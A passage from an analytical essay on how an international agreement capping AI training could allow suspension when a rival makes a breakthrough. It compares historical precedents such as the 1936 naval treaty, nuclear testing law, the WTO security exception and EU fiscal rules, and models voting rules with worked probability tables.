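The Americans had no proof either that an outsider had broken the limits. The secretary of state, Cordell Hull, wrote to London on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of it (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). He still wanted to invoke the clause and to be free to build battleships of any size with guns of any calibre. He would have preferred to use Article 26, which applied whenever a party thought that changed circumstances had materially affected its security, but on its face that article only let a party alter its declared building programme for the year.

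Hull eventually accepted the use of Article 25, on grounds that did not require claiming proof. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* (Hull), he suggested saying that Japan's refusal left the three governments no alternative but to accept the reports. Britain's formal notice, reported in the Press Association's *Navy Strength* on 2 April, made much the same argument that, since Japan would not deny the reports, Britain had to regard them as "substantially correct". The United States gave the same reason. France declined to invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

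Whether they were right to treat silence as evidence depends on how often a rival without a breakthrough would also refuse to answer. In the seven-party example, suppose that a rival with a breakthrough always refuses and a rival without one refuses half the time. A refusal then doubles the odds of a breakthrough, raising the probability from 10% to about 18%, just short of the 20% threshold. If one party already has a positive signal, the refusal raises the probability from 31% to about 47%. On these assumptions, silence supports a suspension only when there is other evidence too, which is roughly the position Britain and the United States were in. If rivals routinely guard their secrets, as AI companies do, a refusal is very weak evidence of a breakthrough.

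The reports that reached Parliament were right about the breach but understated the size of the ships by almost a third. Japan had begun building the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and its sister ship, *Musashi*, at the end of March 1938. Each would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry guns of about 18 inches.

### What consultation achieved in 1938

The three months of consultation produced a new limit. At first Hull had "no intention whatsoever" of accepting one. The British feared that without a ceiling, other European navies would build bigger ships and the competition might spread to smaller types, according to a telegram in U.S. State Department files. By May, Hull was willing to accept a limit of 45,000 tons and keep the existing 16-inch maximum for guns. The State Department told its ambassador that it had agreed to a limit at all largely because of the British arguments.

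Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit unchanged. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three could agree on (Hansard). Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being, and hoped that other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain that day.

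This result is better than the wording of Article 25 would suggest. Each party could decide for itself how far to depart from the limits, yet they ended up with a common ceiling and kept one of the two original limits. Because the parties had to state their proposed departures precisely and discuss them, Britain had a chance to argue, although Hull had warned that the United States might act alone if the others dragged out the talks.

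It is still only one case, and in some ways an easy one. Britain, France and the United States did not expect to fight one another, whereas the parties to an AI agreement may fear each other as much as they fear any outsider. The Second World War began 14 months later, so nobody learned whether the new limit would have lasted. That limit, 45,000 tons, was also too low to match Japan's new ships, which were over 60,000 tons, though the three powers did not know how big they were.

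Article 25 also freed every party three months after any one of them gave notice. France was unconvinced by the evidence, but could not have kept the old limit in force against the others' wishes. In 1937, the British government planned to warn Japan that provoking use of the clause could "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground" (U.S. State Department). An AI agreement could reduce that risk by suspending the cap only to the extent set out in the notice.

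### A trigger fixed in law

A legislature can try to avoid disputes over judgement by specifying the trigger in advance. In 1992 the US Congress barred underground nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state conducted a nuclear test after that date, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". A foreign test would end the ban automatically, without a finding by the president or anyone else.

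India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, less than two years after the ban began. Their tests met the condition for lifting it because Congress had written "a foreign state", which included them both. Neither country was the nuclear rival that most concerned Washington, and their tests hardly weakened the American deterrent, so the condition was met without the United States needing to resume testing. The statute also had no procedure for restoring the ban.

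The United States did not resume nuclear testing in 1998. Lifting the prohibition allowed it to test, but successive presidents chose not to. Making suspension optional can avoid much of the damage from a badly chosen trigger, though it would be unwise to rely on that when seven competitors are waiting to train larger models.

In October 2025 President Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It wasn't clear what that meant. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, but neither involved a nuclear explosion. A few days later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned American tests wouldn't involve nuclear explosions either.

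The condition in the 1992 statute is easier to check than Trump's standard. Seismic stations around the world can detect large underground explosions, whereas "an equal basis" requires somebody to decide which foreign activities count and what would match them. But Trump's standard at least ties the American response to what others are doing, while under the statute one small test by any country removes the whole restriction for good.

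An AI breakthrough produces nothing like the seismic signal of a nuclear test. A drafter could choose a visible trigger, such as a rival completing a data centre above a certain size, but a large data centre may be serving ordinary customers, and a new training method may not need one. The trigger would be easy to verify but could miss the danger it was meant to detect. It would probably work better as a reason to open consultations than as grounds for automatic suspension.

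### Who decides inside a state

When a treaty lets a state judge for itself, some person or office inside that state has to make the judgement. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that in 1938 the American navy, which would get the bigger ships, wanted to escalate alone to be free of outside agreements, while the diplomat Norman Davis wanted to act with Britain. Franklin Roosevelt had the final say, and a note in the margin of Hull's telegram of 8 March reads "OK F.D.R."

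Congress had no vote on leaving the ABM Treaty, although the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued Bush in 2002 for withdrawing without the consent of Congress. A federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that the members had no standing and that it raised a political question unsuitable for a court. A US president could probably leave an AI agreement in the same way, unless the law approving the agreement provides otherwise.

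A domestic law that limits AI development raises the same problem even without a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the United States slow its own companies first and speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent. The research group estimates that the American lead is about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress depends on copying American models and methods.

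The proposal does not specify which official would decide that Chinese dominance was imminent, or on what evidence. In an example, the project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development proceeds at full speed, and at around 40% under a regime that limits risk while keeping the United States ahead of China. An official who wrongly concluded that China was about to win would give up most of that reduction in risk.

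It is unclear whether any AI bill now pending in Congress would let the president waive limits because of a foreign rival. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme. As introduced, it does not appear to contain such a waiver. It also would not limit the pace of development, so a president would have less to waive than under a cap on training.

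If Congress passes a cap, it must choose between the 1992 model, in which the statute defines the event that lifts the cap, and a waiver based on a presidential finding. The president sees the intelligence about foreign laboratories, which is a good reason for a waiver, but also hears from the companies and military officers who most want the limits lifted. Congress could require a written finding and let the waiver lapse unless both houses approved it, which would leave the first decision with the president without making it permanent.

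### How much of the judgement others can review

Self-judging clauses need not be entirely beyond review. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on Ukraine's complaint that Russia had broken trade rules by restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods by road and rail to Central Asia. Russia invoked the security exception, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the panel had no authority to examine that claim.

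The panel disagreed. It divided the exception into parts and applied a different degree of scrutiny to each:

| Question | Who answers it | What the panel checks |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel | Whether it existed as a matter of fact |
| Which security interests are essential? | The state | Whether the state has identified them in good faith and described them clearly enough |
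| Was the action necessary to protect them? | The state | Whether it is at least plausible that the action protects them |

Russia won. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014 and that the transit restrictions could plausibly be connected with it. Russia had to show that the emergency was real, but not that the restrictions were wise or that nothing milder would have worked.

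How much an outsider can review depends largely on the position of a few words. In the trade rules, "it considers" applies to the necessity of the action, so a panel can examine the emergency separately. In the NPT, "it decides" comes before the extraordinary events and covers them as well. Article 25 of the naval treaty resembled the trade exception, because whether the forbidden ship existed was a matter of fact and each party judged only how to respond. An AI agreement could follow the same pattern: *If a developer outside the agreement has trained a model above the cap, a party may exceed the cap to the extent that it considers necessary.* An outsider could then review whether the developer had trained such a model without second-guessing any government's view of its own security.

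Review after the event has limits. Ukraine complained in September 2016 and the panel reported in April 2019. In that much time, an AI company could train several generations of models. A state may also ignore a ruling it dislikes. When other WTO panels found in December 2022 that American tariffs on steel and aluminium were not a response to an emergency in international relations, the United States rejected the rulings and kept the tariffs.

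### Whether an AI treaty should allow an exit at all

People who draft AI treaties disagree about whether a party should be able to leave because a rival has moved ahead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, wants leaving to be very difficult. Finke would let a party leave for that reason.

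MIRI's researchers want a halt led by the United States and China that eventually covers every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. It concludes that the coalition must bring other potential developers into the agreement or suppress their work.

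A detailed version is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. Its withdrawal article uses the supreme-interests wording and requires 12 months' notice, but it makes leaving nearly pointless. During those months, the departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making them. It must also help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still act against it if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

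If a rival breaks out, the other parties are supposed to stop it and keep their own limits. The draft allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies the parties must first try measures such as sanctions. The parties can also act against states that never signed.

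This makes sense if one accepts MIRI's premise, because M is then zero and a party gains nothing by joining the race. The draft also removes the temptation to raise a false alarm for commercial gain, because a party that leaves loses its chips.

The If Anyone Builds It draft still lets each state judge for itself. Where there is credible evidence, "a State Party may undertake" these actions without a prior vote, and an Executive Council of 15 states reviews each action afterwards. A single government could therefore bomb a rival's data centres because it wrongly decided that the rival was about to break out. Under an ordinary exception, the same mistake would only lead it to train a larger model.

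The threshold formula shows how much more evidence a strike should require. Suppose a mistaken strike does 16 units of harm, compared with 1 for a mistaken suspension, and failing to stop a real breakout still does 4. The threshold rises from 20% to 16/(16 + 4), or 80%. One positive signal brings the probability to 31%, which is far from enough, but three independent signals would bring it to about 88%. MIRI would object that failing to stop superintelligence does much more harm than 4. If the figure is 64, the threshold falls back to 20%, and one positive signal is enough to justify a strike. The more firmly a government believes that premise, the less evidence it would need before using force, so the draft ought to require the council's advance approval whenever there is time to get it.

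Enforcement is the other weak point. The coalition might be able to suppress a small state's AI programme, but if the suspected state is China or the United States, a strike could start a nuclear war, and the other parties would probably hold back. They would then face a rival's breakthrough while still bound by the treaty's limits, unless they broke it.

Finke assumes a less powerful coalition. The NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power used in training, and a few countries with smaller but real AI capabilities stay outside. The members cannot switch off each other's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. In Finke's representative case, an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building the facilities. The members should then have time to stay ahead, so Finke would let a party withdraw over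 extraordinary events with four months' notice. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Finke also rates several ways of relaxing or leaving an agreement on accuracy and verifiability. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the danger from AI has been dealt with, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met.

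| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry after a fixed time | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

The ratings alone do not support the recommendation. Finke ranks accuracy first and sovereignty second, and having no exit condition scores better on accuracy. Sovereignty matters because a state that sees no legal way out is more likely to cheat, especially if the others cannot stop it. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the cheating would do more harm than the withdrawals the clause would invite.

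Finke's historical argument for leaving the clause out when there is no outsider is also weaker than it looks. It relies partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but any party could end that treaty after about 14 years, with two years' notice and without giving a reason. Japan did so as soon as it could, which is why the 1936 treaty needed an escalator clause.

The main problem with individual withdrawal is its breadth. Finke justifies it with the case of an outsider that has enough chips to catch up, but the clause would let any party leave over any event it considered extraordinary. China could leave because it distrusted an American laboratory, and the other members would lose both its restraint and their access to its data centres. Finke's case is specific enough for the agreement to use as a trigger for loosening the cap. If an outsider acquires enough chips for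 a training run at the cap, the members could raise the cap as far as they need to stay ahead of that outsider, while continuing to inspect one another.

Even if drafters include no exception, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a state withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the parties could qualify. I doubt it would be so easy. The change must be one the parties did not foresee, and anyone negotiating an AI treaty in 2026 has foreseen that an outsider might catch up. The International Court of Justice also interprets the rule strictly, and in 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to abandon a dam project with Slovakia. A frightened government might make the claim anyway, and without an exception in the treaty it would have no duty to specify how far it intended to go or to consult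 the others for three months first.

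## When the parties decide together by vote

The agreement can keep the cap in place until enough parties vote to suspend it, rather than letting each party free itself. The drafters then have to choose how many votes to require, and that number largely determines which mistakes the parties will make.

### How many votes to require

Suppose each of the seven parties has independent evidence that is right 80% of the time, as before, and votes accordingly. The table shows how often each rule goes wrong and the loss over 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, if a missed emergency is four times as bad as a false alarm (M = 4) or equally bad (M = 1).

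| Votes needed to suspend | False alarms (share of untrue claims) | Missed emergencies (share of true claims) | Loss if M = 4 | Loss if M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 79% | 0.001% | 711 | 711 |
| 2 of 7 | 42% | 0.04% | 381 | 381 |
| 3 of 7 | 15% | 0.5% | 135 | 134 |
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 3.3% | **43** | 33 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 15% | 63 | **19** |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 42% | 170 | 43 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.001% | 79% | 316 | 79 |

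Take the row for five of seven. If there is no breakthrough, each party votes to suspend with probability 0.2, and a false alarm needs at least five such votes. There are 21 ways to pick five parties out of seven, seven ways to pick six and one way to pick all seven:

- exactly five votes: 21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² = 0.00430
- exactly six votes: 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 = 0.00036
- all seven votes: 0.2⁷ = 0.00001

The total is 0.00467, or about 0.5%. If the breakthrough is real, each party votes against suspension with probability 0.2, and the motion fails if three or more do so. The chances of zero, one and two votes against are 0.210, 0.367 and 0.275, so the chance that the motion fails is 0.148, or about 15%.

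Over 1,000 claims, there are 900 × 0.00467 = 4.2 false alarms and 100 × 0.148 = 14.8 missed emergencies. The loss is 4.2 + 4 × 14.8 = 63 when M = 4, and 4.2 + 14.8 = 19 when M = 1.

Requiring four votes of seven is best when M = 4 because a four-to-three vote puts the probability of a breakthrough at 31%, above the 20% threshold for M = 4. Three of the votes in favour cancel the three against, leaving one positive signal. The same vote falls short of the 50% threshold for M = 1. A five-to-two vote leaves three positive signals and a probability of 88%, which is above both thresholds.

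The drafters don't need a precise value for M, because requiring four votes of seven gives the lowest loss for any M between 2.25 and 36, and requiring five does so for any M between about 0.14 and 2.25. Only someone who thinks, like Häggström, that a missed emergency does almost no extra harm would ask for six or seven votes. If fewer than about one claim in 17 is true, requiring five votes is better than requiring four even with M = 4.

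Acting on a single party's signal loses 260 over the same claims, so a simple majority vote avoids more than four fifths of that loss. Most of the gain depends on the parties voting independently and honestly.

### The danger of letting any one party suspend

The top row of the table is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The curse arises when any one of several agents can take an action that affects them all. Each agent wants what is best for everyone and acts if it estimates that the benefit is positive. Since only one agent needs to act, the most optimistic estimate decides, and the group acts too often.

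In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1, meaning the action is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half, even though none of them is selfish or biased. Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty created this situation, because one party's notice eventually freed all the parties.

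A careful party could correct for the curse without a vote, by asking what it should believe if it were the only one that wanted to act. In the seven-party example, one positive signal against six negative ones puts the probability of a breakthrough at about 0.01%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, therefore objects to treating the curse as a problem for every group. But a party can make the correction only if it knows how many others have looked and how good their evidence is. A company eager to resume training also has little reason to make the correction.

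Bostrom and colleagues' simplest remedy is a majority vote among those able to act, so that the decision depends on the middle estimate of the action's value rather than the most optimistic one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

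For a breakthrough exception, the objection is strongest when one party knows something the other six do not. Under majority rule, that party still has only one vote. It needs a way to show the others its evidence before they vote, and if it can't do so without exposing an informant, they may well outvote it even though it alone is right.

### When voters take the rule into account

The mathematical case for majority voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If each party is right 80% of the time, as in the example, the chance of error is 20% for one party, 10% for a majority vote among three and 3.3% for a majority vote among seven.

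The theorem assumes that each party votes according to its own evidence, but even a party that cares only about the common good may have a reason not to. Suppose suspension needs all seven votes and one party has evidence against a breakthrough. Its vote makes a difference only if the other six have voted to suspend. If those six followed their evidence, the breakthrough is about 99% likely despite the seventh party's own evidence, so it should vote to suspend too. But the other parties can reason the same way, and then a vote to suspend no longer shows that a party has seen evidence of a breakthrough.

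Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that when all jurors think like this, some whose own evidence points to innocence vote to convict. If conviction requires a unanimous vote, the probability of a mistaken verdict stays above a fixed level however large the jury becomes, whereas with any smaller fixed share of votes it falls toward zero as the jury grows. They also gave an example in which a jury that must be unanimous convicts innocent defendants more often than one that decides by majority.

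Their reasoning carries over to the seven parties. Let *s* be the probability that a party with a negative signal votes to suspend anyway. In equilibrium such a party must be indifferent, so the odds of a breakthrough, given its own signal and six votes in favour, must equal the 1-to-4 odds that correspond to the 20% threshold:

(1/9) × (1/4) × [(0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*)]⁶ = 1/4

This gives *s* ≈ 0.54. The false-alarm rate under unanimity rises from 0.001% to 3.9%, slightly above the 3.3% under a four-of-seven rule, and the parties still miss 49% of real emergencies. Drafters who required unanimity to prevent false alarms would therefore do no better than if they had required four votes.

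A supermajority requirement that is too high for the parties' real fears gives them a reason to vote against their own evidence. When M = 4, a four-of-seven rule avoids this problem. A party's vote then matters only if the other six are split three to three, so it should vote according to its own signal. Under a five-of-seven rule, its vote matters only if four of the other six vote in favour. In that case, even a party with a negative signal should put the probability at 31%, which is above the threshold, and vote to suspend.

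Parties can also go wrong by ignoring one another. If M = 1, a party with a positive signal puts the probability at 31%, below its 50% threshold, so it will say no if asked whether to suspend. Even if all seven had positive signals, the motion would get no votes. The ballot question should therefore be what each party's own evidence indicates, and the voting rule should combine the answers.

Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) changes the model so that jurors can talk before they vote, or so that a hung jury leads to a new trial. It identifies conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium and finds that unanimity then does better than any other rule. The parties to an AI agreement would certainly talk before voting. But if their signals split four to three, a party with a 20% threshold wants to suspend and a party with a 50% threshold does not, so the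 more cautious one has a reason to misreport what it has seen.

Laboratory evidence only partly supports the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) had volunteers decide in groups of three or six, by majority or by unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Strategic voting probably weakens unanimity's protection against false alarms without removing it, so the better reason to reject unanimity is that it misses real emergencies.

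### When all seven rely on the same report

If all seven parties rely on the same intelligence report, they all vote the same way. The report is wrong 20% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 20% and the parties miss 20% of real emergencies, whether the agreement requires one vote or seven. The loss is 260, the same as for a single party acting alone.

Governments have mistaken agreement among intelligence agencies for independent confirmation. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories depended mainly on one informant, known as Curveball, who had invented the story. The agencies that agreed with one another had read the same interviews, so their agreement did not confirm the claim.

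Partial overlap between the parties' sources is harder to notice than complete overlap. If four parties rely on one report and three on another, a four-vote rule gives the same result as the first report alone. A five-vote rule requires both reports to be positive, which cuts false alarms to 4% but misses 36% of emergencies.

A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a divided one. *When Consensus Acquits* examines courts whose judges may have been captured by an outside interest. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that acquitted a defendant when every judge voted to convict. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the seven parties have all relied on the same report. A vote of six to one rules that out and puts the probability of a breakthrough at 99%, while a unanimous vote puts it at only about 60%. That is enough to suspend a cap, but not to justify a military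 strike with an 80% threshold.

Shared interests also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of a breakthrough. If all seven parties are companies that want to train larger models, they may vote to suspend mainly for that reason. The agreement could at least require each party to state, before the vote, whether its evidence comes from its own sources, an ally or the press, so that the parties can count separate sources as well as votes.

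### Who votes and how much each vote counts

These rates are based on the same evidence as before, but in the second row the accused rival is a member and always votes against suspension.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed emergencies | Loss if M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of seven | 0.5% | 15% | 63 |
| Five of seven, with the accused rival voting | 0.2% | 34% | 139 |
| Four of six, with the accused rival excluded | 1.7% | 10% | 55 |
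| Four of seven, with a veto for each of two members | 1.1% | 36% | 155 |
| A majority in each of two blocs, of four and three members | 0.3% | 27% | 109 |

Excluding the accused rival from the vote helps only if the drafters also lower the number of votes required. If the agreement still requires five votes, removing the rival's vote has the same effect as a vote against. Under a simple majority, exclusion makes no difference in a group of seven, because four votes are needed with or without the rival. Writing the requirement as a share of the members entitled to vote is safer.

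Excluding the accused party from the vote also carries risks. A group of parties could name several rivals in one claim to keep them all from voting, so each claim should exclude only one party. The accused party's allies may also vote to protect it. Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, a member state accused of seriously breaching the Union's values cannot vote on that finding, but the other members must be unanimous. When Poland and Hungary both faced proceedings, each promised to block a finding against the other.

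Bostrom and colleagues discuss a related case, in which one of five nations wants a vote but intends to go ahead with the project whatever the result. They see an argument for excluding that nation from the vote, since it would influence the others without giving anything up. They also warn against limiting the vote to those able to carry out the project, since some may lack the ability only because they judged the project dangerous and stopped. An AI agreement that gave votes only to companies at the frontier would similarly underrepresent those that saw the work as dangerous.

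Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the least willing member decides. In the seven-party agreement, giving two parties a veto raises the rate of missed emergencies from 3.3% to 36%, even if both vote honestly. If the United States and China held the vetoes, each could block every claim about its own country's laboratories. A great power that could never get a suspension approved would probably withdraw from the agreement instead.

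The parties could give more votes to members with more computing power, but computing power is a poor guide to accuracy. In theory, each vote should be weighted in proportion to the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Compared with a party that is right 80% of the time, one that is right 90% of the time should get about 1.6 times the weight, and one that is right 99% of the time about 3.3 times. The parties could not measure accuracy that well, so equal votes after an exchange of evidence are probably good enough. Weights can also create a veto, by accident or design. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, so it can block the most important decisions, which need 85%.

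**Double majorities.** The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its members adjust their limits by a two-thirds vote of those voting if they cannot reach consensus. At first, the members in favor also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. Since a 1990 amendment, they have instead had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. An adjustment binds every member, even those that voted against it.

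Suppose the seven parties were four American companies and three Chinese ones. If all voted honestly, requiring a majority in each bloc (a double majority) would miss 27% of emergencies and do worse than a simple majority. If the four American companies always voted to suspend, however, a simple majority would approve every claim, for a loss of 900. A double majority would also require the votes of two of the three Chinese companies, which would reduce the loss to 135. This safeguard fails when the rival is Chinese and the Chinese companies protect it, so a double majority suits a breakthrough outside both blocs better than one inside either.

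### The EU's escape clause for defence spending

The European Union recently used joint approval to loosen a shared restraint because of an outside threat. Its fiscal rules cap how fast each member state's net public spending can grow. Under a national escape clause, the Council of the EU, where national ministers vote, can let a state exceed that cap.

The Council of the EU's *Council Recommendation allowing Spain to deviate from the maximum growth rates* (2026) describes the procedure. The state makes a request, the European Commission analyses it and makes a recommendation, and the Council may then approve it within four weeks. Exceptional circumstances outside the state's control must have a major impact on its public finances, and the extra spending must not endanger those finances over the medium term. The Council must set a time limit.

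On 19 March 2025 the Commission invited all 27 members to use the clause together to spend more on defence in response to Russia's war against Ukraine. Tidey (2025) reported that finance ministers approved its use by 15 states on 8 July, 16 weeks later. Germany became the sixteenth that autumn, and Austria followed on 17 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Austria authorised to activate escape clause in Stability Pact* (2026). Spain applied on 13 April and became the eighteenth in June.

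Under the suspension, states may exceed their spending limits only by the amount that defence spending has risen, up to 1.5% of GDP a year until the end of 2028. They must keep reporting their figures. If a state signs a contract for military equipment by the end of 2028, the allowance still covers payments on later deliveries. An AI agreement needs a similar provision for models that parties train while the cap is suspended.

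The vote was a much weaker check than the conditions suggest. The Council accepted that even Spain's increase in defence spending, from 0.9% of GDP in 2024 to 1.0% in 2025, had a major impact on the country's public finances. It also described the war as an exceptional circumstance for "each Member State", so when one government succeeded on that point, it helped all the others. Likewise, once the seven parties accept that a rival has made a breakthrough, they will find it hard to refuse the next party that cites the same rival.

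Heimberger (2026) explains in *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires* that since June 2026 the exception has also been able to cover some measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, up to a separate cap of 0.3% of GDP a year. The parties to an AI agreement might be similarly tempted to use a suspension for projects that have little to do with the rival.

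Nine states have not activated the clause, however, including Italy, which has a high public debt. Heimberger suggests that such governments expect extra borrowing now to force larger cuts or tax rises after 2028. That prospect seems to have restrained them more than the need for approval did. An AI developer faces no comparable deterrent, because the model it trains during a suspension may make it richer.

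Joint approval was also easier here than it would be for AI. The Council didn't have to establish whether the war was real. A government that overspends on defence mainly risks its own finances and gives its neighbours some protection, whereas a company that trains above the cap may endanger everyone else. A 16-week wait is tolerable for a budget, but it could be longer than the rival needs to complete its breakthrough.

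### Companies that pause together

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The best-developed proposal is the coordinated pausing scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) summarises the scheme and assesses how American competition law would treat each version.

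The scheme starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models and does not publish related research. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the capability and add precautions, and each resumes only when it meets certain safety thresholds. As Felstead describes it, the scheme does not accept a rival's continued work as a reason to resume early.

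| Version | Why developers pause | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, without any commitment | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another, with tests by a third party | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells the others to pause when one developer's model fails | In between |
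| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

The antitrust risk comes from Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition. But they usually condemn agreements to fix prices or restrict output without considering the justification, and an agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models looks like a restriction of output. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the central difficulty is that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists.

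Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a case in California alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the main evidence is Amodei's essay of 12 September and the other companies' public statements of support the same day. The plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own. A formal vote would be much better evidence of an agreement than these four public statements.

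Voting on when to resume raises further problems under competition law. If four companies refuse a fifth's request to suspend the cap, they have jointly kept a competitor's product off the market. To judge the request, they may also need to exchange training plans and other commercially sensitive information. A vote to lift the cap completely is easier to defend because it restores competition, but a vote to raise the cap to a new common level is another agreement on output. Companies therefore have a legal reason to prefer clauses that let each one leave when it likes. If one departure leads the rest to follow, they end up with the 79% false-alarm rate.

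There are several possible ways around this:

- **A law.** Congress could require developers to pause at specified thresholds and set out how they may resume. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.
- **A professional body.** *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a body comparable to the American Medical Association could prohibit its members from building unsafe AI. It argues only that a court might plausibly weigh the benefits of such a rule, not that the rule would survive.
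- **Official guidance.** The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in February 2026 into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and took comments until 21 May. Felstead wants the guidance to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright.

Companies can also ask the two agencies about a specific plan, but Just Security notes that an answer often takes months. Companies that want to vote on a breakthrough claim would therefore need legal clearance before signing the agreement. The clearance would have to cover the voting procedure, including what information they may share and whether they may refuse a member's request.

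## When an independent body decides

If the parties cannot trust one another's votes, they can let a body with no stake in the answer decide, such as a technical panel, an outside evaluator or a court. For companies, this may also lower the legal risk, since Felstead considers separate contracts with one auditor safer than a pausing agreement. But the body's independence matters little if nobody has to act on its findings, or if all its evidence comes from the party making the claim.

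### Three degrees of authority

In the weakest arrangement, the body only advises the parties, who then vote as they like. In a stronger one, the parties still vote, but nobody may suspend restraint unless the body finds that a rival has made a breakthrough. In the strongest, that finding suspends restraint without a vote.

Suppose the body is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a breakthrough, and its evidence is independent of the parties' evidence. The table shows the loss over the same 1,000 claims, with M = 4 and a four-of-seven vote wherever the parties vote.

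| What the body's finding does | Parties vote honestly | Parties always vote to suspend | Parties always vote against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises the parties | 25 | 900 | 400 |
| Must be positive before the parties can suspend | 55 | 130 | 400 |
| Suspends restraint by itself | 130 | 130 | 130 |

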